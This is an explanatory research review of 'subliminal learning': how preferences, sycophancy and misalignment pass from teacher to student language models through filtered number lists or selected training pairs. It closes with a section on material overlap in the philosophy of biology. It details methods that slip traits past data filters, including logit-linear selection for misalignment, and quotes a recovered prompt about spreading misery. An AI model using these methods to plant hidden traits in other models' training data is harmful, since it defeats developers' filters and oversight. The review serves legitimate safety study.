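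They also assume that $\psi$ is approximately the same in different models. An entry that points towards owls for OLMo will then point the same way for Llama or Qwen, and a subset selected using one model can affect another. In their account, this assumption explains transfer between families. It requires the two models to represent text similarly but does not require a shared initialization.

The low-rank structure seems to come from pretraining. Syla and Li cite earlier work by Golowich, Liu and Shetty, who found that it is absent at initialization and develops as a model trains. They also found consistent relationships of this kind across different language models. Models with unrelated random initial weights could therefore develop similar low-rank structure by learning from similar text.

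The theorem that Shetty presents requires the scoring model to be close to the model from which the student starts. Under that condition and some others, training on the selected entries moves the student's preferences in a direction correlated with the effect of the system prompt. The theorem does not cover transfer to an unrelated model. The assumption about $\psi$ predicts such transfer, and the support for it comes from experiments.

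The account also applies to number lists. When a teacher with an owl prompt writes a list, the average change in log-probability due to the prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim P(\cdot \mid p, s)}\left[\log P(r \mid p, s) - \log P(r \mid p)\right],$$

which is a Kullback–Leibler divergence and so cannot be negative. On average, then, the teacher's lists point towards owls. But if $\psi$ were equally similar across models for numbers and for text, number lists should pass between families about as well as text does. The Qwen-to-Llama result suggests that they do not. Two models may agree closely on what an English sentence implies and much less on what a particular list of numbers does. The log-linear account allows for this, but it does not predict it.

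### Five students of one selection

Hu, Koyejo and Potts later tested logit-linear selection in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They used a small scoring model, OLMo-2-1B, to choose 25,000 of about 740,000 pairs from the Tulu 2.5 data. They made one selection for sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and another for misalignment. They cut each answer to its first 20 tokens for both selection and training.

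Five models were trained on each selection: OLMo-2-1B itself, OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Rnj-1. The last three come from other developers. The sycophancy test measured how much a model's answers to factual questions changed when the user stated a correct or incorrect belief. To test for misalignment, a judge model rated the models' answers to open-ended questions.

All five students showed the trait more strongly than both the untrained model and a student trained on randomly chosen pairs. The evidence for transfer to Llama is stronger here than in Feng and colleagues' number experiment because that experiment had no comparable random control.

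Hu and colleagues then looked for the trait in the selected pairs using SALVE, which searches for a system prompt that would make a given model fit the data better. For almost every student, at least one of three runs found a prompt from which another model could usually guess the trait. With the misalignment data, Qwen produced a prompt about a powerful entity "whose sole purpose is to spread misery and cause suffering". Prompts from the randomly chosen pairs almost never revealed either trait.

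The method's success varied. One prompt that Llama produced from the sycophancy data began "It's me, a friend" and offered the user a film, which showed little sign of flattery. Still, models from other families could often describe the trait that OLMo had used to select the pairs, as one would expect if the data contained a faint meaning that many language models can detect.

### Faint meaning and model-specific signals

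Suppose a teacher model that loves cats writes the number 437 slightly more often than usual. If this happens only because of an accident in the teacher's weights, the signal is model-specific. A copy of the teacher may be able to learn the preference for cats from it, but there is no reason to expect a model with different weights to connect 437 with cats. Other signals carry faint meaning. For example, a teacher that admires Catholicism may use the word "grace" more often, and any model trained on enough English text can associate that word with religion.

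Faint clues in the meaning of a text pass between model families for the same reason that ordinary meaning does. A student that learns from them is generalising from weak evidence in the text, much as it would from stronger evidence. This is not hidden transmission as defined here, however hard the clues are to see. Both faint clues and hidden transmission can get past a filter and change a student's behaviour in ways that surprise its developer.

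Draganov and colleagues (2026) found that preferences can pass between model families through filtered text, as Tang and colleagues note. Feng and colleagues examined one published collection of filtered text, in which the hidden preference was for Catholicism. They searched for words that suggest the religion without naming it, such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment", and found them in about one entry in 200.

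They then had another judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, read a sample of the entries with the same instructions as the original judge. It rejected about half of the entries that contained a listed word and 2% of the others. They had the same teacher write a new collection and used Gemini to filter it. Students trained on this version with rank-1 LoRA named Catholicism about half as often as before. The first filter had evidently missed some meaningful clues, which probably accounted for much of the effect. This comparison used one seed and doesn't show whether the remaining half came from subtler clues or from something without meaning.

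Logit-linear selection may work in a similar way for some traits. A prompt to flatter the user would presumably favour pairs in which the preferred answer starts more warmly, and assistants say things like "Great question!" in the first 20 tokens. Training on thousands of such openings could make a student more sycophantic without any hidden code. The language experiments are harder to explain this way because English answers about everyday subjects contain few hints of Spanish, though some may remain in the choice of topics or phrasing.

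Blank and colleagues argue that the signal in number lists is mostly specific to the model. They extracted steering vectors for ten traits from both Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. If a vector matches the bias behind a text, adding it to the model it came from should make the text easier for that model to predict. The vectors did this most reliably when the same model had written the text. OLMo's vectors made Qwen's number lists harder to predict.

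However, OLMo's steering vectors also had no effect on OLMo's predictions of text in which Qwen was free to express the traits openly. The meaning of that text certainly conveyed the traits, so the test can miss signals that the two models share. The test is better evidence that Qwen's numbers match Qwen's own steering vectors than that the numbers contain nothing another model family could use.

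Human writing associates some numbers with particular subjects, which is why Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations from the misaligned teacher's lists. The pretraining data of both Qwen and Llama could weakly associate certain numbers with cats. The few percent of Llama's answers that named the cat might come from this association or from an accidental pattern shared by the two models. Feng and colleagues' experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

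Researchers could check whether a trait passes between families through meaning in the data by having judges who know the trait, but have not trained on the data, try to tell the teacher's lists from a control teacher's. If the judges cannot, and an unrelated student still acquires the trait, faint meaning becomes a less likely explanation. This test is better than assuming that anything that passes between families must be meaningful, because under that assumption hidden transmission would require shared base weights by definition, whatever experiments found.

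### The limits of a failed transfer

A failed transfer between two model families may only mean that the student had too little data. Feng and colleagues found that even when the teacher and student had identical Qwen base weights, a fully fine-tuned student acquired a preference for dogs only with one million lists. An experiment with the usual 10,000 lists would have found no transfer.

Repeating a small dataset does not make up for its size. In one test, high-rank students trained 40 times on the same 10,000 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats still named the cat less often than students trained twice on 25,800 different lists. Since transfer between families is weaker, it may need much more data than transfer between copies of the same model.

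Sampling a student's answers can also miss a small effect. If training raised the probability of "cat" from 0.001% to 0.05%, a thousand sampled answers would probably contain no cats before or after. Feng and colleagues also measured the probability directly, as Tang and colleagues did. The probability changed before the sampled answers did, and it could change even when the student never named the animal. The evidence that transfer failed is stronger if the probability has not changed either.

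Some failures of transfer disappear when the student is trained differently. Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt in both training and testing, and in a separate version trained only the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. Each change produced transfer in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, which had shown almost none with the standard LoRA recipe. The teacher and student were copies of the same model, so different weights did not cause the earlier failure.

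Researchers could try the same changes on Llama with Qwen's number lists. SALVE could also help explain the weak transfer, because it can recover a prompt from data that do not change the student. If Llama produced a prompt about cats from Qwen's lists, that would mean Llama can use the information in them and the weak transfer is due to training. If it did so only with lists from another Llama, the two families probably connect numbers with cats in different ways.

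## What carries the trait and what the student must share to read it

A list of numbers can pass on a preference for cats only if the teacher's preference changes the numbers it writes and learning to write those numbers makes the student prefer cats. Researchers have proposed several possible carriers for the trait, from single numbers to a direction in the model's activations. The proposals differ in what the teacher and student would need to share.

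### Entangled tokens

Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that the model's output head ties certain numbers to certain animals. A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but its internal features have only a few thousand dimensions. The output head therefore cannot give every token a direction of its own, and raising the probability of one token also raises that of others with nearby directions. Zur and colleagues call such tokens entangled. A teacher that favours "owl" would write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to do the same would become more likely to say "owl".

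To find entangled numbers, they told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved an animal, asked for its favourite, and looked for the number with the highest probability as an answer. They then reversed the test, again without any training. Telling the model "You love the number 23" raised its preference for the cat from 1% to 90%. Prompts of this kind worked for 12 of 18 animals, while fine-tuning on number lists had worked for 7. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in that animal's training lists than in other animals' lists.

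Despite these correlations, entanglement does not seem to be the main cause of transfer. Zur and colleagues restricted a GPT-4.1 nano teacher to tokens with a probability above 5%, which should exclude rare tokens such as "087". The success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%, but much of the effect remained. Schrodi and colleagues trained students only on tokens that were not entangled, and the students still acquired the preference. Blank and colleagues report that a student with a preference for cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal. If training had simply made the word "cat" more probable, it should also have become more probable as an answer to that question.

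The proposed cause also fits Qwen poorly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5 splits even a two-digit number into two tokens. A number such as 087 therefore probably has no single row in the output head that could lie close to the row for "owl".

Zhao and Zhong compared several predictors of transfer in twelve experiments with Qwen. Their three measures based on entangled tokens had correlations between −0.13 and 0.44 with the actual results. A measure based on how the teacher's trait changed the probabilities of all possible outputs did better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.72, so the signal is apparently spread over many numbers.

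### Divergence tokens

Schrodi and colleagues looked at positions in the lists instead of particular numbers. A divergence token is a position where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. Only a small fraction of positions are divergence tokens, but the student does most of its learning from them. Nief and colleagues report that the transfer disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues left these positions out of the loss.

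The effect also does not require the teacher to occasionally write an improbable number. Schrodi and colleagues found transfer without random sampling, and Nief and colleagues got their strongest transfer for cats when the teacher always wrote its most probable token. For eagles, more random sampling produced stronger transfer.

Divergence tokens may explain why new lists helped Feng and colleagues' students more than repeated ones. One such token might distinguish a teacher that loves cats from one that loves owls, but not from one that loves dogs. Many different divergence tokens together would rule out every animal but the cat, and repeating the same lists adds no new tokens. However, Blank and colleagues point out that knowing where the signal is does not explain how writing a particular number at that point makes a student prefer cats.

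### Number frequencies

In some models, the frequencies of the numbers alone carry much of the signal. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's 10,000 lists. They then took lists from the model without the preference and replaced every number with a random draw weighted by those counts, so no number depended on the prompt or on the numbers before it.

Students trained on these lists kept 40% to 92% of the original transfer across four animals and three variants of Pythia-160M. In four OLMo-1B models, students kept only 5% to 36% of the transfer for elephants. Earlier tests had suggested that transfer depends on the order of the numbers. Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all of a teacher's lists, which preserves their frequencies but destroys their order, and transfer fell sharply in GPT-4.1 nano. Schrodi and colleagues got the same result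 with Qwen and Gemma.

The share of transfer that survived also changed during pretraining. It was 62% for dogs in Pythia-160M at the final checkpoint and close to 100% at steps 115,000 and 125,000. The share depended mostly on the teacher's checkpoint and very little on the student's.

In all these tests, the teacher and student were made from the same model or from checkpoints of one training run. A model with different weights could learn the same frequencies just as easily, since they are only counts of how often each number occurs, but learning them may not change its favourite animal.

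### Steering vectors

Blank and colleagues proposed an explanation for that last step. Inside a language model, each layer adds its results to a running vector called the residual stream. A preference for cats corresponds roughly to a shift of this vector in one direction. Let $h_0$ be the activations of the untrained model at the start of its reply, $h_S$ those of the trained student, and $x$ a request for numbers. Blank and colleagues define

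$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_0(\text{cat prompt}, x) - h_0(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\right],$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_S(\text{neutral prompt}, x) - h_0(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\right].$$

The teacher vector is the average shift that the system prompt causes, and the student vector is the average shift that training causes. If the student learns to behave as though it had the prompt, the two vectors should point the same way. In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, their cosine similarity rose steadily during training, but it stayed at about 0.1 for a control student.

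To find out whether the vectors cause the transfer, Blank and colleagues removed and added them:

| Vector | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Remove it from the prompted teacher while it writes the lists | The student acquires almost none of the preference |
| Teacher | Add it to the model while it writes the lists, with no cat prompt | The student acquires the preference |
| Student | Reset the trained student's activations along it to their original values | More than half of the preference disappears |
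| Student | Add it to the untrained model | The model shows the preference without training |

The results were similar when the teacher wrote code or paraphrased ordinary text. They also held when the teacher had acquired its preference through fine-tuning, in which case the student named the cat 19.2% of the time. Adding the student vector to the untrained model reproduced 58% of the preference, and removing it from the student took away more than 80%. One vector therefore explains most, but not all, of the effect in these experiments.

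Students can learn a vector even if it has no meaning. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, and the students' activations shifted in the same directions without any visible change in behaviour. They conclude that distillation passes on the vector in general, and that a trait appears only if the vector produces one. This could explain why preferences for some animals do not transfer. Across 16 animals, the preferences that the teacher vector could induce in Qwen were mostly the ones that passed to students, with a rank correlation of 0.75. For four animals, including giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect on preferences and no preference passed to students.

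Tang and colleagues found a similar relationship among Pythia teachers, but it disappeared once they accounted for how strongly each teacher preferred the animal. In Pythia, at least, steering success may add little information beyond the strength of the teacher's preference.

### Why the side effects on numbers differ between models

Adding a cat vector to a model's activations makes words about cats more probable. It also slightly changes the probabilities of numbers, because the model computes those from the same activations and nothing in pretraining forces the two to stay separate. A filter removes the words about cats but leaves the changes to the numbers. A student that starts from the teacher's base weights can fit the teacher's number lists better by shifting its activations along the cat vector, which also changes how it answers questions about animals.

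Blank and colleagues confirmed the link between the vector and the numbers. Qwen predicted the teacher's lists better with the cat prompt than without it, and adding the vector alone gave about 32% of that improvement.

In a model with different weights, the cat vector would have different side effects. Suppose that three numbers are equally likely at first and that each model's cat vector changes their log-probabilities as follows (the figures are invented):

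| Number | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 437 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 112 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 805 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A cat-loving teacher made from model A writes the number 437 more often. A student can fit the teacher's lists better by moving along its own cat vector if the products of the teacher's and the student's changes add up to a positive number. A student made from model A has the same changes as the teacher, so each product is a square. The sum is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14, and the student moves towards cats. For a student made from model B, the sum is −0.03 − 0.04 + 0.01 = −0.06, so the student moves slightly away from cats.

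Blank and colleagues also trained students on number lists from other models:

| Teacher | Student | Names the cat before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-3-7B | 1.5% | 1.7% |
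| OLMo-3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Sharing a developer and much of the training recipe was evidently not enough for strong transfer between Qwen models of different sizes. The table has no control students, so it can't rule out weak transfer. For example, when an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers was paired with a Qwen student, the student's rate of naming the tiger fell from 8.4% to 2.6%, but it might have fallen further if the teacher had not had that preference.

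The result was different for two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one of which reasons at length before it answers. Each version's steering vectors made the other version's number lists easier to predict, but they helped more with lists from their own version. Both versions come from the same base model, so some of the side effects on numbers seem to survive a lot of separate training after pretraining.

### Where a single vector falls short

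Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a single steering vector could reproduce the skills their students had acquired. They fitted the vector directly on labelled task examples, which the students never saw, and added it at the layer where it worked best.

| Test | Fitted vector | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, ordinary inputs ($R^2$) | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Random network, inputs halfway between whole numbers ($R^2$) | 0.11 | 0.29 |
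| Random network, inputs written as words ($R^2$) | −0.13 | 0.16 |
| Counting letters, counts from 0 to 10 | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| Counting letters, counts from 11 to 15 | 0.0% | 11.1% |

The vector did as well as the student on the random network's ordinary inputs but much worse on unfamiliar ones, so the students had learned something that this vector could not reproduce. The fitted vector acted at only one layer and only on the last token of the prompt, so the students might still have learned several vectors at different layers. A vector taken from the student's own activations, as in Blank and colleagues' experiments, might also generalize better than one fitted to labelled examples.

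*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* compares students of teachers given a steering vector with students of teachers given a system prompt. In the first group, training shifted the student's activations along the teacher's vector, most strongly at the layer where the teacher had received it. Students of prompted teachers showed little such shift, although they acquired the preference at least as well. Training only a steering vector on the prompted teachers' lists, instead of a whole LoRA update, did not reliably produce the preference.

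Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of vector. The cat vector in these comparisons came from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the cat prompt on a model that was about to write numbers, so the two vectors need not be similar. The failure to train a working vector on the prompted lists is harder to explain.

Nief and colleagues' results suggest one possible reason for it. In their Qwen students, applying the LoRA update only at the word "Qwen" in the default system prompt recovered most of the preference, while applying it everywhere else recovered very little. A steering vector that acts throughout the text would approximate such an update poorly. At ranks below 64, the update's largest component alone produced most of the effect, so the student may still learn mainly one direction but apply it at particular places.

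### LoRA and the optimizer

If students mostly learn one direction, LoRA should help transfer, because a low-rank update can shift activations in only a few directions. Nief and colleagues go further and claim that the whole effect is an artifact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama or OLMo. Feng and colleagues did find transfer under full fine-tuning, but they used far more lists than either group.

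Blank and colleagues' experiments with steered teachers are consistent with Feng and colleagues' on this point. Blank and colleagues used 10,000 lists in their main experiments but generated 100,000 for each steered teacher. With this larger dataset, fully fine-tuned students picked up traits such as talking like a pirate, though less often than students trained with LoRA.

Researchers also disagree about the role of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Blank and colleagues found that the preference passed to the student with Adam but not with SGD, even when they adjusted the learning rates so that both runs fitted the number lists about equally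 well.

Blank and colleagues traced the failure under SGD to a small fraction of the LoRA weights with very large gradients. These weights take most of the change, and the weak signal along the teacher vector gets lost. When they froze the tenth of the weights with the largest gradients and used one step size for the rest, the preference passed to the student. So the student needed some way to keep a few weights from dominating, but it did not need Adam's separate step size for each weight.

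Tang and colleagues then obtained transfer in Pythia-160M using full fine-tuning with plain SGD, at a much higher learning rate than Adam needs. Nief and colleagues had also found transfer with SGD after tuning, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result. Tang and colleagues' result shows that hidden transmission requires neither LoRA nor Adam, though both can still greatly affect its strength. Pythia-160M is also far smaller than the models in which SGD failed.

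The training recipe may also explain why some studies found Llama-3.1-8B so resistant to trait transmission. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Llama students trained on 30,000 number lists from a prompted Llama teacher named the target animal almost 100% of the time. Because Llama can learn readily from number lists, a mismatch between the models becomes a more likely explanation for the weak transfer from Qwen to Llama, although the two studies used different settings.

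### Related traits

Students do not always end up with the teacher's exact preference. Zhao and Zhong gave teachers a favourite colour, animal, city or tree and measured how training changed the probability of every other answer in the same category. For a teacher with trait $z$ and a possible answer $z'$, their measure is

$$SL(z, z') = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)}\right],$$

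averaged over ten questions $q$. In their main comparison of 900 cases, across five models and several kinds of training data, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait in 75.3%. In 56.4% of cases, at least one answer from the same group, such as another shade of green for an emerald teacher, did so.

In an extreme example, the student of a teacher that preferred vermilion was about 50,000 times as likely as a control student to answer "red", but only 1.2 times as likely to answer "vermilion". Such ratios can exaggerate the importance of answers that were very rare to begin with. However, when Zhao and Zhong compared the final probabilities, other answers were also often more likely than the one matching the teacher's trait.

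An experimenter who tests only for the teacher's trait could therefore record a failure when the student has shifted to a closely related trait. This matters most for transfer between different models, where the expected effects are small. If a teacher that prefers lions led a Llama student to name tigers, the student would count as unaffected in most of the studies so far.

The steering-vector account would explain this pattern, since the vectors for emerald and green probably point in similar directions. Zhao and Zhong found that the effect of adding the teacher's prompt vector to an untrained model predicted the pattern of gains better than any measure based on entangled tokens, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.81. They also prompted teachers to love two colours at once. When the two colours' vectors pointed in opposing directions, the student favoured one colour more than the control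 student did and the other less in 58% of pairs, compared with 22% when the vectors were aligned.

Broad patterns of transfer between groups, such as reds and greens, recurred in all five models. Their median correlation between models was 0.72 for cities, 0.59 for colours and 0.46 for animals. These correlations suggest that different models arrange these traits in roughly similar ways. They do not show transfer between models, because every student had a teacher made from its own base model.

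### Noise in both models' weights

The side effects on numbers could reflect faint meaning, such as a link between cats and the number nine, or they could be accidents of the weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* describes an attempt to separate these explanations by adding noise to a model before the experiment begins. Each weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W + \sigma\,\mathrm{std}(W)\,\varepsilon,$$

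where $\varepsilon$ is a matrix of independent random numbers, $\mathrm{std}(W)$ is the spread of the original weights, and $\sigma$ is 0.10 for Gemma-2B and 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B. At higher levels the models could no longer follow the instructions for writing lists. The same noisy copy then serves as both teacher and student.

With noise added, the gain in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama, and the result held across ten random draws of the noise. If faint meaning carried the trait, noise should have weakened the transfer by blurring what the model had learned about numbers. The result shows that accidental connections can carry a trait when both models have them. It is weaker evidence that such connections explain the transfer in ordinary models, because noise might also make a student easier to change in general.

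*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* suggests a possible next experiment that adds different noise to the teacher and the student, to test whether the two must share the accidental details of their weights. The paper also claims that transfer requires a shared initialization, but the noise test does not establish this. The noise was added to models that had already been trained, so the test concerns their base weights, not the random numbers from which pretraining began.

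The same work compares the teacher to a random network, in which similar prompts, such as one about lions and one about tigers, need not produce similar number lists. Zhao and Zhong's results count against that part of the comparison, because related colours tended to change the number probabilities in similar ways. The connections between traits and numbers could still be accidental. If a trait's direction affects the number probabilities roughly linearly, similar directions will have similar effects, even though the numbers they favour are arbitrary.

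### Preferences without a teacher

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed a model's favourite animal without using a teacher at all. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on nearly 20,000 lists of uniformly random numbers between 0 and 999, which could not contain a trace of any preference. They then estimated how training on each number affected the model's answers about elephants. Let $g_n$ be the gradient of the loss on one number in a list, and $g_e$ the gradient of the loss on the answer "elephant", minus the average for 16 other animals. A small training step on that number moves the model towards elephants if

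$$g_n \cdot g_e > 0.$$

Long and Paulo trained a fresh copy of the model on the same lists but excluded the 27% of numbers with the most negative scores from the loss. The new model named the elephant in 80% of its answers, up from 17% before training. The same procedure raised the share of answers naming the cat from 2% to 54% and the wolf from 4% to 45%, but hardly changed the share naming the polar bear. Excluding randomly chosen numbers made little difference, and excluding the numbers with the highest scores made the model almost stop naming the target animal.

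The effect came from many numbers, each pushing the model slightly towards elephants or away from them, rather than from a small set of special numbers. When Long and Paulo left out one tenth of the ranking at a time, the rate for elephants rose steadily from 1% without the most favourable tenth to 50% without the least favourable.

As in log-linear selection, selected data replaces the teacher, but here the scores used to select it come from the student's own gradients. The experiment therefore isolates the student's part in hidden transmission. Even meaningless numbers affect the student's preferences, and a teacher's lists can pass on a trait if they happen to contain more of the numbers that push the student toward it.

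Long and Paulo report in a preliminary note that the most effective numbers differ between models, even those trained by the same recipe with different random seeds or data orders. This fits the Pythia results, in which changing only the order of the pretraining data greatly weakened transfer. Two students can start with the same random weights and still come to respond to numbers differently.

### Weights, representations and output mapping

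When the teacher and student share base weights, a trait has the same side effects on the numbers they generate. Shared base weights are not strictly necessary, since Tang and colleagues used number lists to pass preferences between Pythia and OLMo. A shared initialization can help only indirectly, by leading two models to develop similar side effects, as it apparently did in Pythia, and pretraining can remove that advantage.

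Similar internal representations are not enough for a trait to pass between models through number lists. Qwen and OLMo each have a direction for cats that changes their answers about animals, and in Zhao and Zhong's experiments different models grouped related traits in much the same way. Yet number lists that Qwen generated with the cat trait had almost no effect on OLMo, and OLMo's lists had none on Qwen. The trait changes different numbers in each model's lists.

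The student therefore needs a similar output mapping, meaning that the trait has to change the probabilities of the same outputs in similar ways in both models. Let $a_T(n)$ and $a_S(n)$ be the changes that the trait causes in the log-probability of the number $n$ in the teacher and the student, and let $p(n)$ be how often the number occurs without the trait. To a first approximation, the student moves towards the trait in proportion to

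$$\sum_n p(n)\, a_T(n)\, a_S(n).$$

With the same base weights, the two changes are equal and the sum is positive, as in the shared-initialization theorem, but with unrelated weights the sum can have either sign and will usually be small. In the digit networks, compatible output heads align the two changes. In a language model, the mapping from the trait's direction to the output also depends on all the layers in between, so matching heads alone would probably not be enough.

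This condition allows for the weak transfer seen between different models, because the side effects in two models can partly match. It does not explain why one model is a better teacher or student than another, because the sum stays the same if the two swap roles. Tang and colleagues found large differences between the two directions.

The condition may also explain why ordinary text has sometimes carried traits between model families better than numbers have, since models pretrained on similar documents are likely to be more alike in how they process words than in how they process numbers.

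## Material overlap as a condition of reproduction in the philosophy of biology

Offspring might need some of their parent's material to resemble the parent, which would make material overlap a condition of heredity. They might need it to count as offspring at all, which would make it a condition of reproduction. Or overlap might only be the usual reason organisms pass on their traits so accurately. The debate in the philosophy of biology is mostly about whether reproduction requires overlap. James Griesemer (2000), in *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance*, made overlap central to his account of reproduction but did not claim that heredity requires it.

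### Heredity as a correlation

Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles:

- Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
- These different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
- There is a correlation between parents and offspring in how much they contribute to future generations, so fitness is heritable.

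A population evolves by natural selection while all three principles hold. The principles require a correlation between parents and offspring but don't specify its cause. Darwin also developed his theory without knowing the mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he worked before genetics and discussed heredity in terms of visible traits such as height and coat colour. Later versions of the principles usually require the traits that affect fitness to be heritable, rather than fitness itself.

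To measure heredity for a trait such as height, biologists plot each offspring's value against its parent's and fit a straight line. The slope of the line is

$$h^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_p, z_o)}{\mathrm{Var}(z_p)},$$

where $z_p$ is the parent's value (the average of both parents in a sexual species), $z_o$ is the offspring's value, $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the covariance of the two across the population, and $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance among the parents. Geneticists often define $h^2$, the heritability, more narrowly as the share of variation due to the additive effects of genes. The slope equals that share only if parents and offspring have no other reason to be alike.

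The slope measures resemblance relative to the rest of the population. If three parents are 10, 12 and 14 cm tall and their offspring are 20, 22 and 24 cm tall, the slope is 1, even though every offspring is much taller than its parent. If all the offspring are instead 12 cm tall, the slope is 0, even though one of them matches its parent exactly.

Heritability determines how far a population responds to selection, according to the breeder's equation:

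$$R = h^2 S.$$

Here $S$ is the average trait value of the individuals that breed minus the average of their whole generation, and $R$ is the resulting change in the population's average from that generation to the next. Suppose a population of birds has an average beak depth of 9 mm, and the birds that survive a drought to breed average 10 mm. Then $S$ is 1 mm, and if $h^2$ is 0.7, the next generation should average 9.7 mm.

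The equation follows from the fitted line. Parents that differ from the average by $S$ have offspring that differ from it by $h^2 S$. This assumes that the relationship is linear and that the average would stay the same without selection. If each offspring's beak were 1 mm shallower than its parent's, a population with $h^2 = 1$ and $S = 1$ mm would not change, even though it met Lewontin's conditions. Godfrey-Smith (2007) notes in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that the standard verbal summaries are open to counterexamples and don't fully match formal models.

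Neither formula includes a term for genes or material. People also inherit religious beliefs and fortunes from their parents, two examples given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and both could produce a positive slope without being transmitted through the egg or sperm. Heredity measured this way does not require a trait to be passed on through the parent's material.

But as Godfrey-Smith points out in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the measure depends on knowing which individuals are the offspring of which parents. If material overlap is part of what makes one thing the parent of another, then every case of heredity involves overlap, even when the trait itself passes in some other way. So whether heredity needs overlap depends partly on what reproduction is.

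### Griesemer's definition of reproduction

Griesemer uses "heredity" for a relation between parents and offspring that is measured as a correlation and can have many causes. For example, turtles build their nests from beach sand, so similar nests can recur down a line of turtles without containing any part of an earlier nest. His condition of material overlap applies instead to reproduction, the process that creates new individuals.

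Under Griesemer's definition of reproduction, the parent must produce new individuals that contain some of its own parts, and those parts must give the offspring the capacity to develop. By development Griesemer means, at a minimum, acquiring the capacity to reproduce.

Cell division meets both requirements. When a cell splits in two, the new cells initially consist entirely of parts of the old one. Before a new cell can divide, it usually has to grow and copy its chromosomes, using machinery from the parent cell. Cutting a loaf of bread in half also makes two things out of one, with complete material overlap, but neither half can develop into something that divides again.

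The definition does not require offspring to resemble their parents in particular traits. Godfrey-Smith uses ferns to show why. A fern's spores grow into small plants, usually flat and heart-shaped, whose sex cells fuse and grow into ferns again. Each generation looks very different from its parents but receives from them both material and the capacity to develop.

DNA replication also involves material overlap. The double strand separates, and each single strand serves as the template for a new partner, so each daughter molecule has one old strand and one new one. Every molecule therefore overlaps with its immediate parent, but after ten rounds of copying, only two of the 1,024 molecules contain a strand of the original. Even in this standard example of material overlap, the new strand takes its sequence from the old one but none of its matter.

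### Reproduction and copying

Richard Dawkins described evolution in terms of replicators, which are things that get copied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes the reproducer as a generalization of that idea. Griesemer objects that copying and reproduction are different processes. A photocopy of a painting resembles the painting but contains none of its material. If the canvas is torn in half, each half contains some of that material but resembles the painting in quite different ways.

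One reason to keep the two processes apart is that two objects can be alike even if neither came from the other. The movement of material from parent to offspring does create a genealogy, so, as Griesemer puts it, "In biology you follow the stuff".

Another reason to require material overlap is that abilities generally depend on working mechanisms, and a parent can pass on the mechanism itself in an egg or a dividing cell. A blueprint, by contrast, is useful only to a receiver that already has the means to act on it.

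The distinction also separates biological from cultural evolution. Griesemer counts evolution as biological if the things that evolve reproduce in his sense, with material overlap and development. Ideas that spread through speech or writing do not reproduce in this sense, but he accepts that they might still evolve if they vary and differ in fitness. His definition therefore does not require overlap for evolution in general.

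### Retroviruses, prions and jumping genes

Godfrey-Smith agrees that material overlap is important in many kinds of reproduction, but thinks a definition requiring it is too narrow for a general theory of evolution. He calls reproduction "formal" when the parent determines the offspring's form without contributing matter to it.

His main example is the retrovirus, a kind of virus that stores its genes as RNA. HIV is one. It reproduces as follows:

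1. A virus particle infects a cell and causes the cell's DNA to acquire a copy of the viral sequence.
2. The cell later transcribes this DNA back into viral RNA.
3. The viral genes also lead the cell to make the proteins for new virus coats.
4. The new RNA and proteins form new virus particles.

The infected cell supplies the material for every new retrovirus particle. A fragment of the parent might end up in a new particle by accident, but Godfrey-Smith notes that this could happen in only a small proportion of offspring and that the process doesn't depend on it. Retroviruses still have clear lines of descent, reliably pass on small variations and evolve by natural selection.

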